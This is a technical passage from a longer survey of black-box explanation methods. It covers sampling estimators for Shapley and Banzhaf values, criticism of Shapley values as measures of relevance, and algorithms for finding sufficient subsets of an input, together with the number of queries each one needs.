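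Solving the full regression would take all 2^*d* queries. KernelSHAP instead samples masks with probabilities proportional to w and solves the regression on those. *Shapley Values* (2025) notes that if the classifier is a weighted sum, the answer is exact once the sampled masks are varied enough to determine the coefficients. Permutation sampling shares this advantage, but the "maximum sample reuse" estimators described below do not.

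Covert and Lee (2021) analysed the variance of the sampled regression. Its solution combines a matrix, which records how often components occur together in the sampled masks, with a vector, which records how the outputs relate to the masks. The matrix's expected value is known, and Covert and Lee built a variant, described in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025), that uses this exact matrix instead of the sampled one. They proved that the variant is unbiased and derived its variance for large samples, but it was less accurate than plain KernelSHAP. The case of a weighted sum shows why this can happen. In plain KernelSHAP, the sampling errors in the matrix and vector cancel, but with an exact matrix, the vector's errors remain.

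Their other change, paired sampling, worked much better. For each mask in the sample, it also queries the complement, which keeps exactly the components that the mask removes. Almost every later estimator does this, but for some years nobody could explain in general why it helped so much.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Any value function is the sum of an odd part, half the difference between v(S) and v of the complement, and an even part, half their sum. Shapley values depend only on the odd part. For an even function, the change that *i* makes in any order is the negative of the change it makes in the reversed order, so the two cancel in the average. In the spam example, *lottery* alone gives 1 and so does its complement, *free* and *prize*. The odd part is therefore zero for this pair, and the output they share doesn't affect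 the Shapley values. With paired masks, the regression fits the odd and even parts separately, so the even part can't affect the estimate.

A related proof in *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) shows that paired KernelSHAP gives the same estimates as a regression that also includes every product of two components. Interactions between two components therefore cause no error once the sample determines the fit. The spam filter has an interaction among three words, and pairing alone cannot remove the error it causes.

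### Estimating Banzhaf values

A simple average can estimate the Banzhaf value of every component from the same set of queries. For each query, a coin toss for each component determines whether it is kept or removed before the classifier is run. The estimate for component *i* is the average of all the outputs, each multiplied by 2 if *i* was kept and by −2 if it was removed. Wang and Jia introduced this "maximum sample reuse" for Banzhaf values in 2023, and it also works for Shapley values with other multipliers.

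This method's weakness is noise. Witter and colleagues explain that its variance depends on the squared outputs, whereas the direct method's variance depends on differences between neighbouring outputs. Suppose a classifier's score always lies between 0.90 and 0.95. No component can change the score by more than 0.05, but each query adds about +1.85 or −1.85 to the running total. After 1,000 queries, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.06, which is larger than the maximum possible effect of 0.05.

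Regression removes most of this noise, because the remaining noise comes only from the part of the output that the surrogate fails to fit. For Banzhaf values, the regression should weight all masks equally and leave the sum of the coefficients unconstrained. LIME solves this regression when it uses coin-toss masks and a very wide kernel, so its users may be estimating Banzhaf values without realizing it.

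### Leverage SHAP

KernelSHAP draws masks in proportion to their weight in the regression, a plausible rule with no deeper justification. Musco and Witter replaced it with a rule from the theory of large regressions, which samples data points in proportion to their leverage, a measure of how much the fit depends on each point. This gives a nearly optimal fit from a small part of the data, but computing 2^*d* leverages would normally take the exhaustive computation that sampling is meant to avoid.

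For Shapley values they found a formula. The constraint fixes the sum of the coefficients, so only the mask minus its own average matters. If the mask keeps *s* components, this centred mask has squared length *s*(*d* − *s*)/*d*. Musco and Witter show that the full regression, with all its masks, determines the coefficients equally well in every direction the constraint leaves open. A mask's leverage is then just *d* times its weight times its squared length:

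*d* · [1 / (C(*d*, *s*) · *s*(*d* − *s*))] · [*s*(*d* − *s*)/*d*] = 1 / C(*d*, *s*).

The factor *s*(*d* − *s*) cancels. All masks of one size have the same leverage, and the leverages of all masks of that size sum to 1. Sampling by leverage therefore means drawing a size from 1 to *d* − 1 with equal probability and then a random mask of that size. For 100 components, the three ways of drawing masks compare as follows.

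| Share of draws | One component kept or one removed | 35 to 65 components kept |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses (Banzhaf) | about 10^−28 | 99.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 20% | 12% |
| Leverage SHAP | 2% | 31% |

The full algorithm also pairs masks with their complements and never draws the same pair twice. It includes each pair independently, with a probability that depends only on the sizes of its masks, and it searches for probabilities that make the expected number of queries match the budget. With 100 components and 1,000 queries, the sample has about ten masks of each size. With 10,000 queries, it has all 200 masks that keep or remove a single component and about 101 of every other size.

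#### What the theorem bounds

Musco and Witter prove that a number of queries of order

*d* log(*d*/δ) + *d*/(εδ)

is enough for the following guarantee. With probability 1 − δ, the estimated coefficients have a regression misfit, summed over all masks, of at most 1 + ε times the misfit of the true Shapley values. For fixed ε and δ, the number of queries grows only slightly faster than *d*.

The theorem bounds the errors only in total, because the sum of the squared errors equals *d* times the excess misfit. For the spam filter, the true values have the smallest possible misfit, 1/9. If the estimates have a misfit within 10% of that (ε = 0.1), their squared errors can add up to 3 × 0.1 × 1/9 = 1/30. The estimate for *free*, whose true value is 0.17, could then be anything from 0.02 to 0.32, an error of up to nearly 90%.

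Musco and Witter restate the bound in terms of a ratio γ, which compares the part of the classifier's behaviour that a weighted sum misses with the part it captures. The total squared error is at most εγ times the sum of the squared Shapley values. The median γ was between 0.14 and 0.40 on four small datasets, while for the spam filter γ is 2. In simulations, the error of every regression method they tested grew with γ, so a classifier with strong interactions is also harder to explain in practice.

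Any method that only queries the classifier may need all 2^*d* queries to guarantee an estimate of each Shapley value to within a fixed factor. For example, a classifier might output 0 for every mask except possibly one unknown mask. Some Shapley values are nonzero if that exception exists, and all are zero if it doesn't, so the method has to find out whether it exists.

KernelSHAP had no comparable guarantee when Musco and Witter first submitted their paper, but Chen and colleagues supplied one in 2025. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) puts Leverage SHAP and KernelSHAP in one framework. For bounded outputs and a leading error term of the usual size, it finds that on the order of *d* log² *d* samples are enough for Leverage SHAP and *d* log⁴ *d* for KernelSHAP. These are upper bounds with unstated constants, so they don't prove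 that KernelSHAP needs more queries.

#### How accurate it is

The experiments used eight datasets and boosted decision trees, for which an algorithm that reads the trees can compute exact Shapley values. Musco and Witter gave each method between 5 and 160 queries per component and measured the squared error relative to the sum of the squared true values, over 100 runs. On average, Leverage SHAP had half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the widely used SHAP library.

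That average includes the datasets with 8, 10 and 12 features, where the error fell by about 75% but one could simply query all 256 to 4,096 masks. On the four larger datasets, with 60 to 101 features, the error fell by about 35% on average.

The comparison of partial versions is more informative. These are the mean errors on Communities, the largest dataset, with 10 queries per component:

| Method | Relative squared error |
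|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, unpaired | 0.118 |
| Leverage SHAP, unpaired | 0.067 |
| Permutation sampling (SHAP library) | 0.029 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 0.026 |
| KernelSHAP, SHAP library | 0.023 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.014 |

Pairing cuts the error by a factor of four to five, and sampling by leverage roughly halves it. Most of the improvement over the original KernelSHAP thus comes from pairing, which was already in use. An error of 0.014 still means that the vector of errors is 12% as long as the vector of true values. That is accurate enough for the components with the largest values, but too inaccurate to rank the small ones.

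The tested program also differs slightly from the one in the theorem, because it fixes the number of masks of each size in advance instead of leaving it to chance. Musco and Witter believe, but have not proved, that the guarantee carries over. A version with random counts did about equally well. When Musco and Witter added heavy noise to the outputs, the advantage over the library's KernelSHAP shrank and sometimes reversed. Such noise can arise when v is an average over a few random replacements.

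### Estimators since Leverage SHAP

Leverage SHAP still approximates the classifier by a weighted sum, and its error depends on what the sum doesn't capture. Later estimators fit more flexible approximations, but it is difficult to make them converge to the Shapley values of the classifier rather than those of the approximation.

Regression MSR, the method of Witter and colleagues, uses the additivity of Shapley values. It fits a model f, whose Shapley values can be computed exactly, to the sampled outputs of v. It then estimates the Shapley values of the remainder v − f by maximum sample reuse and adds them to those of f. A good fit leaves a small remainder and therefore little noise. A poor fit makes the estimates less accurate, but they still converge to the same values. The estimates are also unbiased if the fit and the correction use separate samples. If f is a weighted sum and both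 steps use the same samples, the method is identical to Leverage SHAP. With boosted trees as f, its error can be 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's, but the trees need enough samples to learn from, and at small sample budgets they did worse than KernelSHAP.

PolySHAP instead adds products of components to the regression. The result is easy to convert to Shapley values, since each product's coefficient is split equally among its components, as in the spam example. The obstacle is the number of products, because with 100 components, a regression with all pairs and triples has 166,750 coefficients and needs even more queries.

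Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues used their result about odd parts to derive a method called OddSHAP. It queries paired masks, fits boosted trees to the outputs, and uses the trees to pick out the strongest interactions among an odd number of components. Then it runs the constrained regression with those terms added. The researchers compared eleven estimators at roughly 100 queries per component. The table shows some of the estimators' mean squared errors, divided by Leverage SHAP's.

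| Classifier (components) | Permutation sampling | Regression MSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text network (14) | 8.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Image network (16) | 3.4 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Trees, cancer data (30) | 3.4 | 9.4 | 0.13 |
| Trees, health survey (79) | 5.6 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Trees, crime data (101) | 3.6 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.5 against 2.6 for Regression MSR and 3.25 for Leverage SHAP. But all the large gains are on classifiers that are boosted trees, which should be easy for a method that fits boosted trees. On the two neural networks, OddSHAP reduced Leverage SHAP's error by factors of 1.7 and 2.7, and Regression MSR did slightly better. Those networks had at most 16 components, because computing exact values for comparison requires evaluating every mask. It is therefore unclear how much the newer methods would gain on a network with 100 components.

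FFD-RD, another method in the comparison, uses a fixed design whose number of queries grows with *d*² and assumes that at most four components interact at once. Its accuracy relative to Leverage SHAP depended heavily on the kind of classifier: its error was one fiftieth of Leverage SHAP's on the cancer trees but 21 times as large on the text network.

OddSHAP also loses its advantage with fewer than 10 queries per component. It then has too little data for its regression and returns the Shapley values of the fitted trees, which are about as accurate as the alternatives. Its own computing time grows with the cube of the number of queries, so Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions when the number of queries is large.

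### Do Shapley values measure relevance?

All this work brings the estimates closer to the exact Shapley values, but Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang argue that the exact values are themselves misleading. They judge the values against a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the instance's values guarantees the classification, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

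*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four features, each 0 or 1. The decision tree outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise. The instance has all four features at 0, so the output is 0. Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 guarantees this result, and no smaller set does. Feature 1 is irrelevant because its value makes no difference while the other three stay at 0.

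Here v(S) is the average output over all inputs that agree with the instance on S. The Shapley value of feature 1 is then 0.172, and features 2, 3 and 4 get −0.120 each. Feature 1 has the largest absolute value, even though it is irrelevant, because most subsets leave some of the other features open. When nothing else is fixed, fixing feature 1 at 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. The Shapley value includes such cases in its average even though all the features of the actual instance are known.

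Replacing removed features with a fixed value, instead of averaging over inputs, doesn't help here. If every removed feature becomes 1, feature 1 gets 0.25 and the others get −0.083 each.

To see how common the problem is, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four features. For at least one instance, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in 61.7% of the functions and ranks first in 1.9%. Each function has 16 instances, and the rates per instance are lower, at about 10% for the wrong order and 0.16% for an irrelevant feature ranked first. Their earlier paper, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), also describes the opposite fault, a relevant feature with a Shapley value of exactly zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with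 any number of variables. These results don't show how often the problem occurs in trained classifiers, which are not a random sample of all possible functions.

Feature 1 has a positive value, so it pushes towards 1, and one could reply that nobody would cite it as a reason for the output 0. Marques-Silva and Huang answer that feature 1 plays no part in changing the output to 1 either, since no minimal change that does so involves it. They also found functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one whose value has the same sign, although this affects only about 1% of instances.

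Shapley values and relevance measure different things. The null-player property guarantees a value of 0 only to a feature that never affects the value of any subset. Feature 1 does affect some subsets, so the example violates none of the four properties. The Shapley values correctly divide the difference between this output, 0, and the average output, 3/16. Relevance has no degrees, so it treats *lottery*, *free* and *prize* alike in the three-word message, although *lottery* is enough by itself.

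This reply justifies the definition, but not the common practice of reading the longest bar in a chart of Shapley values as the main reason for the decision. Marques-Silva and Huang call the concept "fundamentally flawed", which goes further than their example supports. The values in the example are exact, however, so it does show that better sampling won't make that reading safe. A rejected applicant who wants to know which facts were enough for the refusal is asking for a sufficient set.

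## Parts of the input that are enough for the decision

In the strict sense that Marques-Silva and Huang use, a set S of components is sufficient if every input that agrees with the instance on S gets the same decision. Complexity theorists call such a set a certificate, and it is also called an "abductive explanation" or a "sufficient reason". The whole instance is always sufficient, so the informative sets are the minimal ones.

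The three-word message has two minimal sufficient subsets, *lottery* alone and *free* with *prize*, but a list of weights does not show this. Suppose a second filter outputs 1 only if *lottery* appears with at least one of the other two words.

| | First filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (*lottery*, *free*, *prize*) | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Banzhaf values | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
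| Minimal sufficient subsets | *lottery*; *free* with *prize* | *lottery* with *free*; *lottery* with *prize* |

Both filters mark the full message as spam, and their weights are identical. But a sender who deletes *free* and *prize* gets past only the second filter.

Weights work better in other cases. If a classifier flags a message whenever at least 10 of 20 words are present, a message with all 20 words has 184,756 minimal sufficient subsets. Twenty equal weights and a threshold describe the classifier's rule much more briefly.

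### Every setting of the rest, most settings, or one

The probabilistic definition replaces "every input" with "most inputs". It needs a distribution D from which to draw the inputs z, and a required probability τ:

Pr[f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S] ≥ τ.

A different test deletes everything outside S and checks whether the decision stays the same. This tries only one setting of the parts outside S, so the decision could still change under other settings.

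A hypothetical sentiment classifier labels "good, not bad" as positive. As long as *good* is present, the label changes to negative only when *not* remains without *bad*. *Good* passes the deletion test because the classifier labels that word alone as positive. It is not strictly sufficient, because the classifier labels "good, not" as negative. If a coin toss decides whether to keep each of the other two words, the label stays positive in three cases out of four, so *good* is sufficient with probability 0.75.

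The tests also require different numbers of queries. Suppose someone proposes 5 words of a 100-word message as the reason for its label. The deletion test takes one query. Estimating the probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 740 random queries, however long the message is. Checking strict sufficiency takes 2^95 queries, or about 4 × 10^28, unless one knows something about the classifier.

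Strictly sufficient subsets also tend to be long, because absolute certainty often requires many features, as *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) points out. In an extreme case, a classifier with 20 yes/no features could follow feature 1 everywhere except on the 19 inputs that match the instance on feature 1 and differ from it in exactly one other feature. Feature 1 is then sufficient with a probability above 99.99%, but the only strictly sufficient subset contains all 20 features. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) give a milder example, an invented loan applicant whose approval has a strict explanation with six conditions. Two of the conditions concern income and debt, and 98% of the applicants who meet those two are approved.

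### Anchors: spending queries where they matter

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presents a method that finds probabilistic sufficient subsets using only queries. An anchor is a rule made of conditions that the instance meets, such as "the words *not* and *bad* are present" or "the credit score is at most 649". Its precision is the probability that a perturbed input satisfying the rule gets the instance's label, and Ribeiro and colleagues require at least 0.95. Its coverage is the probability that a perturbed input satisfies the rule. Among rules that are precise enough, the method searches for the one with the largest coverage.

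For text, the method replaces words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring similar ones. For tables, it draws the other values from real rows. With coin tosses and blanks instead, the spam filter gives these figures:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| (no conditions) | 0.625 | 1 |
| *free* | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| *prize* | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| *lottery* | 1 | 0.5 |
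| *free* and *prize* | 1 | 0.25 |

Anchors would return *lottery*, so the user would not learn that *free* and *prize* are also enough.

The search starts from the empty rule and adds one condition at a time. Each round has to find the most precise of many candidates, and testing them all equally would waste queries on hopeless ones. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each candidate rule is a machine, and one play means drawing a perturbed input that satisfies the rule and querying the classifier on it. An existing algorithm, KL-LUCB, decides which machines to play:

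1. Compute a confidence interval for the precision of every candidate.
2. Pick the candidate with the highest estimate, and the rival whose interval reaches highest.
3. Make one query for each of these two and update their intervals.
4. Repeat until the top of the rival's interval is at most ε above the bottom of the leader's.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the winner's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's. Ribeiro and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. If the winner's interval contains 0.95, the method keeps querying until the interval lies entirely above or below 0.95. Showing that the precision is above 0.95 takes at least 59 queries at 95% confidence, even if all return the original label, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

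The full method keeps the ten best rules in each round instead of one, and drops any rule with less coverage than the best anchor found so far. The number of queries depends on how close the candidates are, and near-ties can make it very large unless the user sets a cap. A 100-word message has 100 candidates in the first round and up to 945 in the second, so even one query per candidate can total more than a thousand.

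A system that answers questions about pictures replied "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor was the single word *What*. The system also answered "dog" when asked what toenail was paired in the flowchart.

Ribeiro and colleagues measured how well 26 students could predict a classifier's output on new inputs. The students could answer "I don't know", and precision was calculated only from the predictions they made.

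| Precision (%) | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8 | 68.3 | 100.0 |
| Re-arrest | 83.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| Picture questions, image 1 | 61.5 | 57.5 | 93.0 |
| Picture questions, image 2 | 68.4 | 76.3 | 98.9 |

Students made predictions for only 25% to 43% of the inputs after seeing an anchor, compared with 54% to 89% after seeing a LIME explanation. Much of the benefit of anchors seems to be that people could tell when the explanation did not apply. After a second explanation, the advantage disappeared on the income data (87.4% for anchors, 89.9% for LIME) but appeared on the re-arrest data (95.8% for anchors, 72.9% for LIME).

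Near a decision boundary, an anchor can become nearly as long as the instance. The income classifier predicted with a probability of only 0.57 that one person earned more than $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction had to include nine of the twelve attributes.

The search for an anchor can also return a long one when a short one exists. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) describes a classifier that outputs 1 when exactly one of two particular features is on. Those two features always form a certificate. But fixing either one alone leaves the precision at one half, the same as fixing an irrelevant feature, so a search that adds one feature at a time has no basis for choosing a relevant one. With 100 features and ties broken at random, it would collect about 35 on average. Keeping ten rules helps here, but Blanc and colleagues note that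 this version also fails on similar examples.

### Removing components until the decision fails

Backward selection starts from the whole instance instead. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) uses it to find sufficient input subsets. These subsets pass the deletion test, meaning that the classifier's score stays above a threshold when each feature outside the subset is replaced by its average value. The procedure repeatedly removes the component whose loss lowers the score least, until nothing is left. It then restores components in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold again. The restored components are the first subset. The procedure sets them aside and searches the rest of the instance for another, stopping when the remaining components no longer support the decision.

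For the spam filter, the procedure finds both sufficient subsets. If it breaks the first tie by removing *lottery*, it finds *free* with *prize* on the first pass and *lottery* on the second. If it removes *free* first, it finds them in the opposite order. Carter and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers every pattern when the score is the maximum over separate patterns, provided that each pattern is strong enough on its own, has a different strength, and fails if any component is removed.

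The subsets it finds never overlap, though. For the second filter, it would report *lottery* with either *free* or *prize* and then stop, because nothing else is enough without *lottery*.

Each step tries every remaining component, so a full pass over *d* components takes *d* + (*d* − 1) + … + 1 = *d*(*d* + 1)/2 queries. That is 5,050 queries for 100 words and about 308,000 for the 784 pixels of a small image of a handwritten digit. Finding *k* subsets takes on the order of *d*²*k* queries, although a graphics processor can run all the queries of one step together.

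Carter and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts ratings from beer reviews. When LIME was limited to the same number of words, the words it selected often failed to preserve the prediction. This was expected, because only backward selection used that criterion to select words. A fairer test used 422 networks that predict where proteins bind to DNA. Biologists already know the relevant patterns for this task, and the subsets from backward selection matched them more closely than the other methods' explanations did.

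### Using a model of the data

Anchors measures precision on perturbed inputs, many of which may never occur. Wang and colleagues instead use a model of the data to estimate the likely values of the missing features, given the features in the subset S. The probability that the decision stays the same is hard to compute exactly, even for simple models, so they choose an S of at most *k* features that maximises the average score over the likely completions. Among equally good subsets, they choose the most probable one.

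A high average score also guarantees a minimum probability. Let T be the decision threshold, U the highest score possible with S fixed, and P the probability that the decision stays the same. Completions that keep the decision score at most U, and the others score below T, so the average is less than P·U + (1 − P)·T. Rearranging gives

P > (average score − T) / (U − T).

With a threshold of 0.5, an average of 0.9 and a maximum of 1, the decision holds with a probability above 0.8.

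The average score also distinguishes 0.51 from 0.99, which the probability of keeping the label does not. But computing it exactly requires reading the classifier's parameters, and works only for particular pairings of data model and classifier, such as a decision tree with a suitably structured data model. Someone limited to queries could estimate it by drawing completions from the data model and averaging their scores.

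### How many queries a certificate needs

None of these procedures guarantees a short certificate from a modest number of queries for every classifier. Blanc, Lange and Tan proved such a guarantee for most instances, assuming yes/no features and an instance drawn uniformly at random. Let C be the size of the smallest strict certificate, averaged over all inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm finds a subset of features that fails to preserve the decision with probability at most ε. The subset's size is polynomial in C, 1/ε and 1/δ, and the number of queries is polynomial in these and *d*.

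Their algorithm also adds one feature at a time, but it chooses the feature that most reduces noise sensitivity, the probability that the output changes when each feature has a small chance of being redrawn. In the two-feature example, this distinguishes the relevant features from the irrelevant ones. If each feature has a 10% chance of being redrawn, the output changes with probability 0.095. Fixing either relevant feature lowers that probability to 0.05, while fixing an irrelevant one leaves it unchanged.

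The theorem shows that such certificates are possible in principle, but the proof's polynomial bound on the size of the subset exceeds 10^50 features when ε and δ are 0.1, even before constants. The theorem also covers only most masks. When the features are the components of one message, the full message corresponds to the mask that keeps everything, which may be an exception.

#### Monotone classifiers

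A classifier is monotone if adding a component can never turn a 1 into a 0. If such a classifier still outputs 1 with everything outside a subset deleted, it also outputs 1 for every other setting of the deleted components. One query is therefore enough to prove strict sufficiency, where 2^95 might otherwise be necessary. The spam filter is monotone, so its sufficient subsets are the same under the strict definition and the deletion test.

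An algorithm that Angluin published in 1988 uses this property. It removes each component once and puts it back if the decision changes. A component that was necessary stays necessary as the set shrinks, so *n* components take *n* queries. In the spam example, trying the words in the order *free*, *prize*, *lottery* leaves *lottery*, whereas trying *lottery* first leaves *free* and *prize*. Both sets are minimal, but only the first is the smallest possible.

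Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Query Complexity of Certification* that the number of queries can grow much more slowly than *n* if every input, not just the instance, has a strict certificate of at most *k* components.

| Access to the classifier | Enough | Necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone, changing one component at a time from inputs already queried | *n* | order *n* |
| Monotone, any queries | order *k*⁸ log *n* | order *k* log *n* |
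| Not necessarily monotone, any queries | order 2^*k* *k* log *n* | order 2^*k* + *k* log *n* |
| Monotone, random examples only | order 2^*k* *k* log *n* | order 2^*k* + *k* log *n* |

The faster algorithm starts from random masks instead of the instance. Each mask keeps each component with probability *p*. The probability that the output is 1 rises with *p*, and the algorithm searches for the *p* at which it is one half. For the spam filter, this probability is *p* + *p*² − *p*³, which reaches one half when *p* is about 0.40. At that value of *p*, adding or removing *lottery* changes the output 84% of the time, compared with 24% for each of the other words. The algorithm therefore fixes *lottery* as present, which makes the output always 1. On larger problems, it repeats this step until the output is constant, combines several such searches to fit the instance, and trims the result using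 Angluin's method.

The last row of the table concerns people who can't choose their queries, such as a researcher with a file of past decisions. Even if the classifier is monotone, the number of examples they need can grow exponentially with *k*.

These growth rates can mislead when explanations are short enough to read. If *k* is 5, then *k*⁸ is 390,625, so, ignoring constants, Angluin's method needs fewer queries until the input has millions of components. The exponential bound is also smaller than *k*⁸ log *n* until *k* reaches 37. The assumption about *k* may also be hard to satisfy. For example, a majority vote of 101 features is monotone, but its certificates have 51 components.

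#### Are real classifiers monotone?

Some classifiers are monotone by design. For example, a lender can require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. Reversing the coding of features with negative weights also makes a weighted sum monotone, but someone with only query access must first find out which features those are.

Monotonicity is harder to assume for text. Ribeiro and colleagues show a sentiment network for which "not bad" is positive and "not good" is negative, so *not* can raise or lower the score. The network may still be monotone on the masks of a particular sentence, but this isn't guaranteed. When Carter and colleagues removed pixels from an image of a handwritten digit, the network's score sometimes fell and later rose again, which cannot happen with a monotone score. Their procedure therefore removes all the pixels before rebuilding the subset, instead of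 stopping when the score first drops below the threshold.

One pair of queries can disprove monotonicity, but confirming it by queries alone requires checking exponentially many pairs. A certificate that relies on monotonicity is therefore only as reliable as the reason for believing the classifier is monotone.

### Recent algorithms with a size limit

The method of Koriche and colleagues returns weights, but with a guarantee about sufficiency. The explanation is a weighted sum with at most *k* nonzero weights, and it must equal the classifier's output for the instance. For example, an interest rate of 8% might be the sum of −3 points for a low debt ratio and +11 for a short credit history. The explanation's relevance error is the scaled average squared difference between the classifier's output for the instance and its outputs for inputs with the same weighted sum. For yes/no decisions,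 this is the probability that an input with the same weighted sum gets a different decision.

Minimising that error exactly is infeasible for large networks, so they minimise the fidelity error, which is the surrogate's average error on random inputs near the instance. The probability of an input decreases by a factor of e^−σ for each feature that differs from the instance. They prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^*k* × fidelity error.

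An input agrees with the instance on all *k* chosen features with probability 1/(1 + e^−σ)^*k*. Every such input has the same weighted sum as the instance, so at least this share of inputs has that sum. The average error among inputs with that sum is therefore at most (1 + e^−σ)^*k* times the overall average error. For *k* = 5, this factor is 32 if all inputs are equally likely (σ = 0), but only 1.9 if σ = 2, when each feature differs from the instance about 12% of the time.

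One version of the method solves the fitting problem exactly by integer programming. The number of queries it needs is polynomial in *k*, 1/ε and log *d*, where ε is the allowed sampling error, and doesn't depend on σ. A faster version finds an approximate solution, but the number of queries required for its guarantee grows roughly as e^2σ. Both versions had lower relevance error than LIME in the experiments, although LIME isn't designed to minimise it. The guarantee is weak if no sum of *k* weights fits the classifier well.

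Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, look for at most *k* features that usually determine the classifier's decision across all inputs, so their result does not explain the decision on any particular input. Their algorithm detects groups of features that matter only together. On artificial classifiers of the two-feature kind and larger ones like it, the algorithm found the best set in all 130 runs. Greedy selection found it in 7 of the 120 runs where at least two features had to act together. On nine real datasets, the algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for greedy selection, whose error was never more than 0.018 above the optimum.

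The guarantee assumes that features are independent, and it requires a very large number of queries. For yes/no features, each extra feature in the explanation multiplies that number by about four. Koriche and Bounia used a hundredth of the samples the theory prescribes in their experiments, which they justified by trial runs. Even with this reduction, their formula gives about 35 billion queries for 20 features and *k* = 5, at the accuracy they chose. Twenty yes/no features have only about a million possible inputs, and Koriche and Bounia checked the results by computing the true optimum exactly. Any savings in queries would have to come on larger inputs, but with about 60 features the method took several hours, and no feature was influential enough to pass its selection threshold.

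## How many queries an explanation needs

A simple argument seems to rule out querying for large inputs:

1. A method that treats the classifier as a black box learns about it only from queries.
2. An instance with *d* components has 2^*d* masks.
3. An explanation depends on the outputs for all of those masks.
4. The number of queries therefore grows exponentially with *d*.

*COMET* (2023) makes this kind of argument about models that predict how fast a short block of machine code will run. It estimates how many altered blocks an ideal explanation would have to cover, and concludes from these large numbers that such explanations are intractable in practice. Other inputs are far larger. A single record of how a piece of malware behaved can easily take up several hundred megabytes, according to Pevný, Lisý and colleagues in *Explaining Classifiers Trained on Raw Hierarchical Multiple-Instance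 Data* (2022). *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) makes the milder claim that explanation by random sampling requires many runs of the network and therefore a lot of computation.

The first two steps are correct. The conclusion holds for strictly sufficient subsets of an arbitrary classifier, because a single exception among the masks breaks the guarantee. But most attributions are averages, which can be estimated from a sample of outputs even when they depend on all of them.

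### Estimating an average

In a message of 100 words, the Banzhaf value of one word is the average of 2^99 differences. Each difference has only a tiny effect on the average, and a random sample of them gives a good estimate. Opinion polls work for the same reason. A poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a country as for a city, because its error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the population size.

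Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues (2009), in *Approximating power indices*, worked out the error for Banzhaf values, which political scientists use to measure the power of voters in a council. Their method draws a random subset that contains component *i*, queries it with and without *i*, and records whether the output changes. After *m* draws, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives

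Pr(|estimate − true value| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*m*ε²).

Keeping the error below 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 740 draws, the same number as for estimating the probability that a subset is sufficient, but each draw now takes two queries. The number of draws does not depend on the number of components. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*m*, so halving it takes four times as many draws. The formula assumes a 0/1 output that adding a component can raise but never lower. Without that assumption, it requires four times as many draws.

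The subsets need to be chosen at random. Bachrach and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can match this accuracy with a number of queries polynomial in *d*. If a method's masks are predictable, two classifiers can agree on all of those masks and differ on all the others. The method then returns the same estimate for both classifiers, even though their averages may be far apart.

Sampling separately for each component would multiply the cost by *d*, which Wang and Jia's maximum sample reuse avoids. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) introduces it for a different purpose, in which the components are training examples and one "query" means training a whole model, but the mathematics is the same. With probability 1 − δ, all *d* estimates are within ε of the true values after a number of queries of order

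log(*d*/δ) / ε².

The logarithm appears because all *d* estimates must succeed at once, so each may fail with probability at most δ/*d*. The chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of queries, so even a very small δ/*d* doesn't require many more queries. For outputs between 0 and 1, if one subtracts ½ from each output and then multiplies by 2 or −2, Hoeffding's inequality gives *m* = 2 ln(2*d*/δ)/ε².

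| Components | Masks | Queries for every Banzhaf value to within 0.05 (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^30 | 6,600 |
| 10,000 | 10^3,010 | 10,300 |
| 100,000 | 10^30,103 | 12,200 |

Going from 100 to 100,000 components does not even double the number of queries.

### Contributions too small to see

An error of 0.05 is useless, however, if the contributions are much smaller. Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the full and the empty input. If that difference is 1, the average value is 1/*d*, which is 0.01 for 100 components and 0.00001 for 100,000. To estimate a typical value, the error must be at most 1/*d*. Since the error shrinks as 1/√*m* with *m* queries, this takes on the order of *d*² queries, or 10^4 for 100 components and 10^10 for 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

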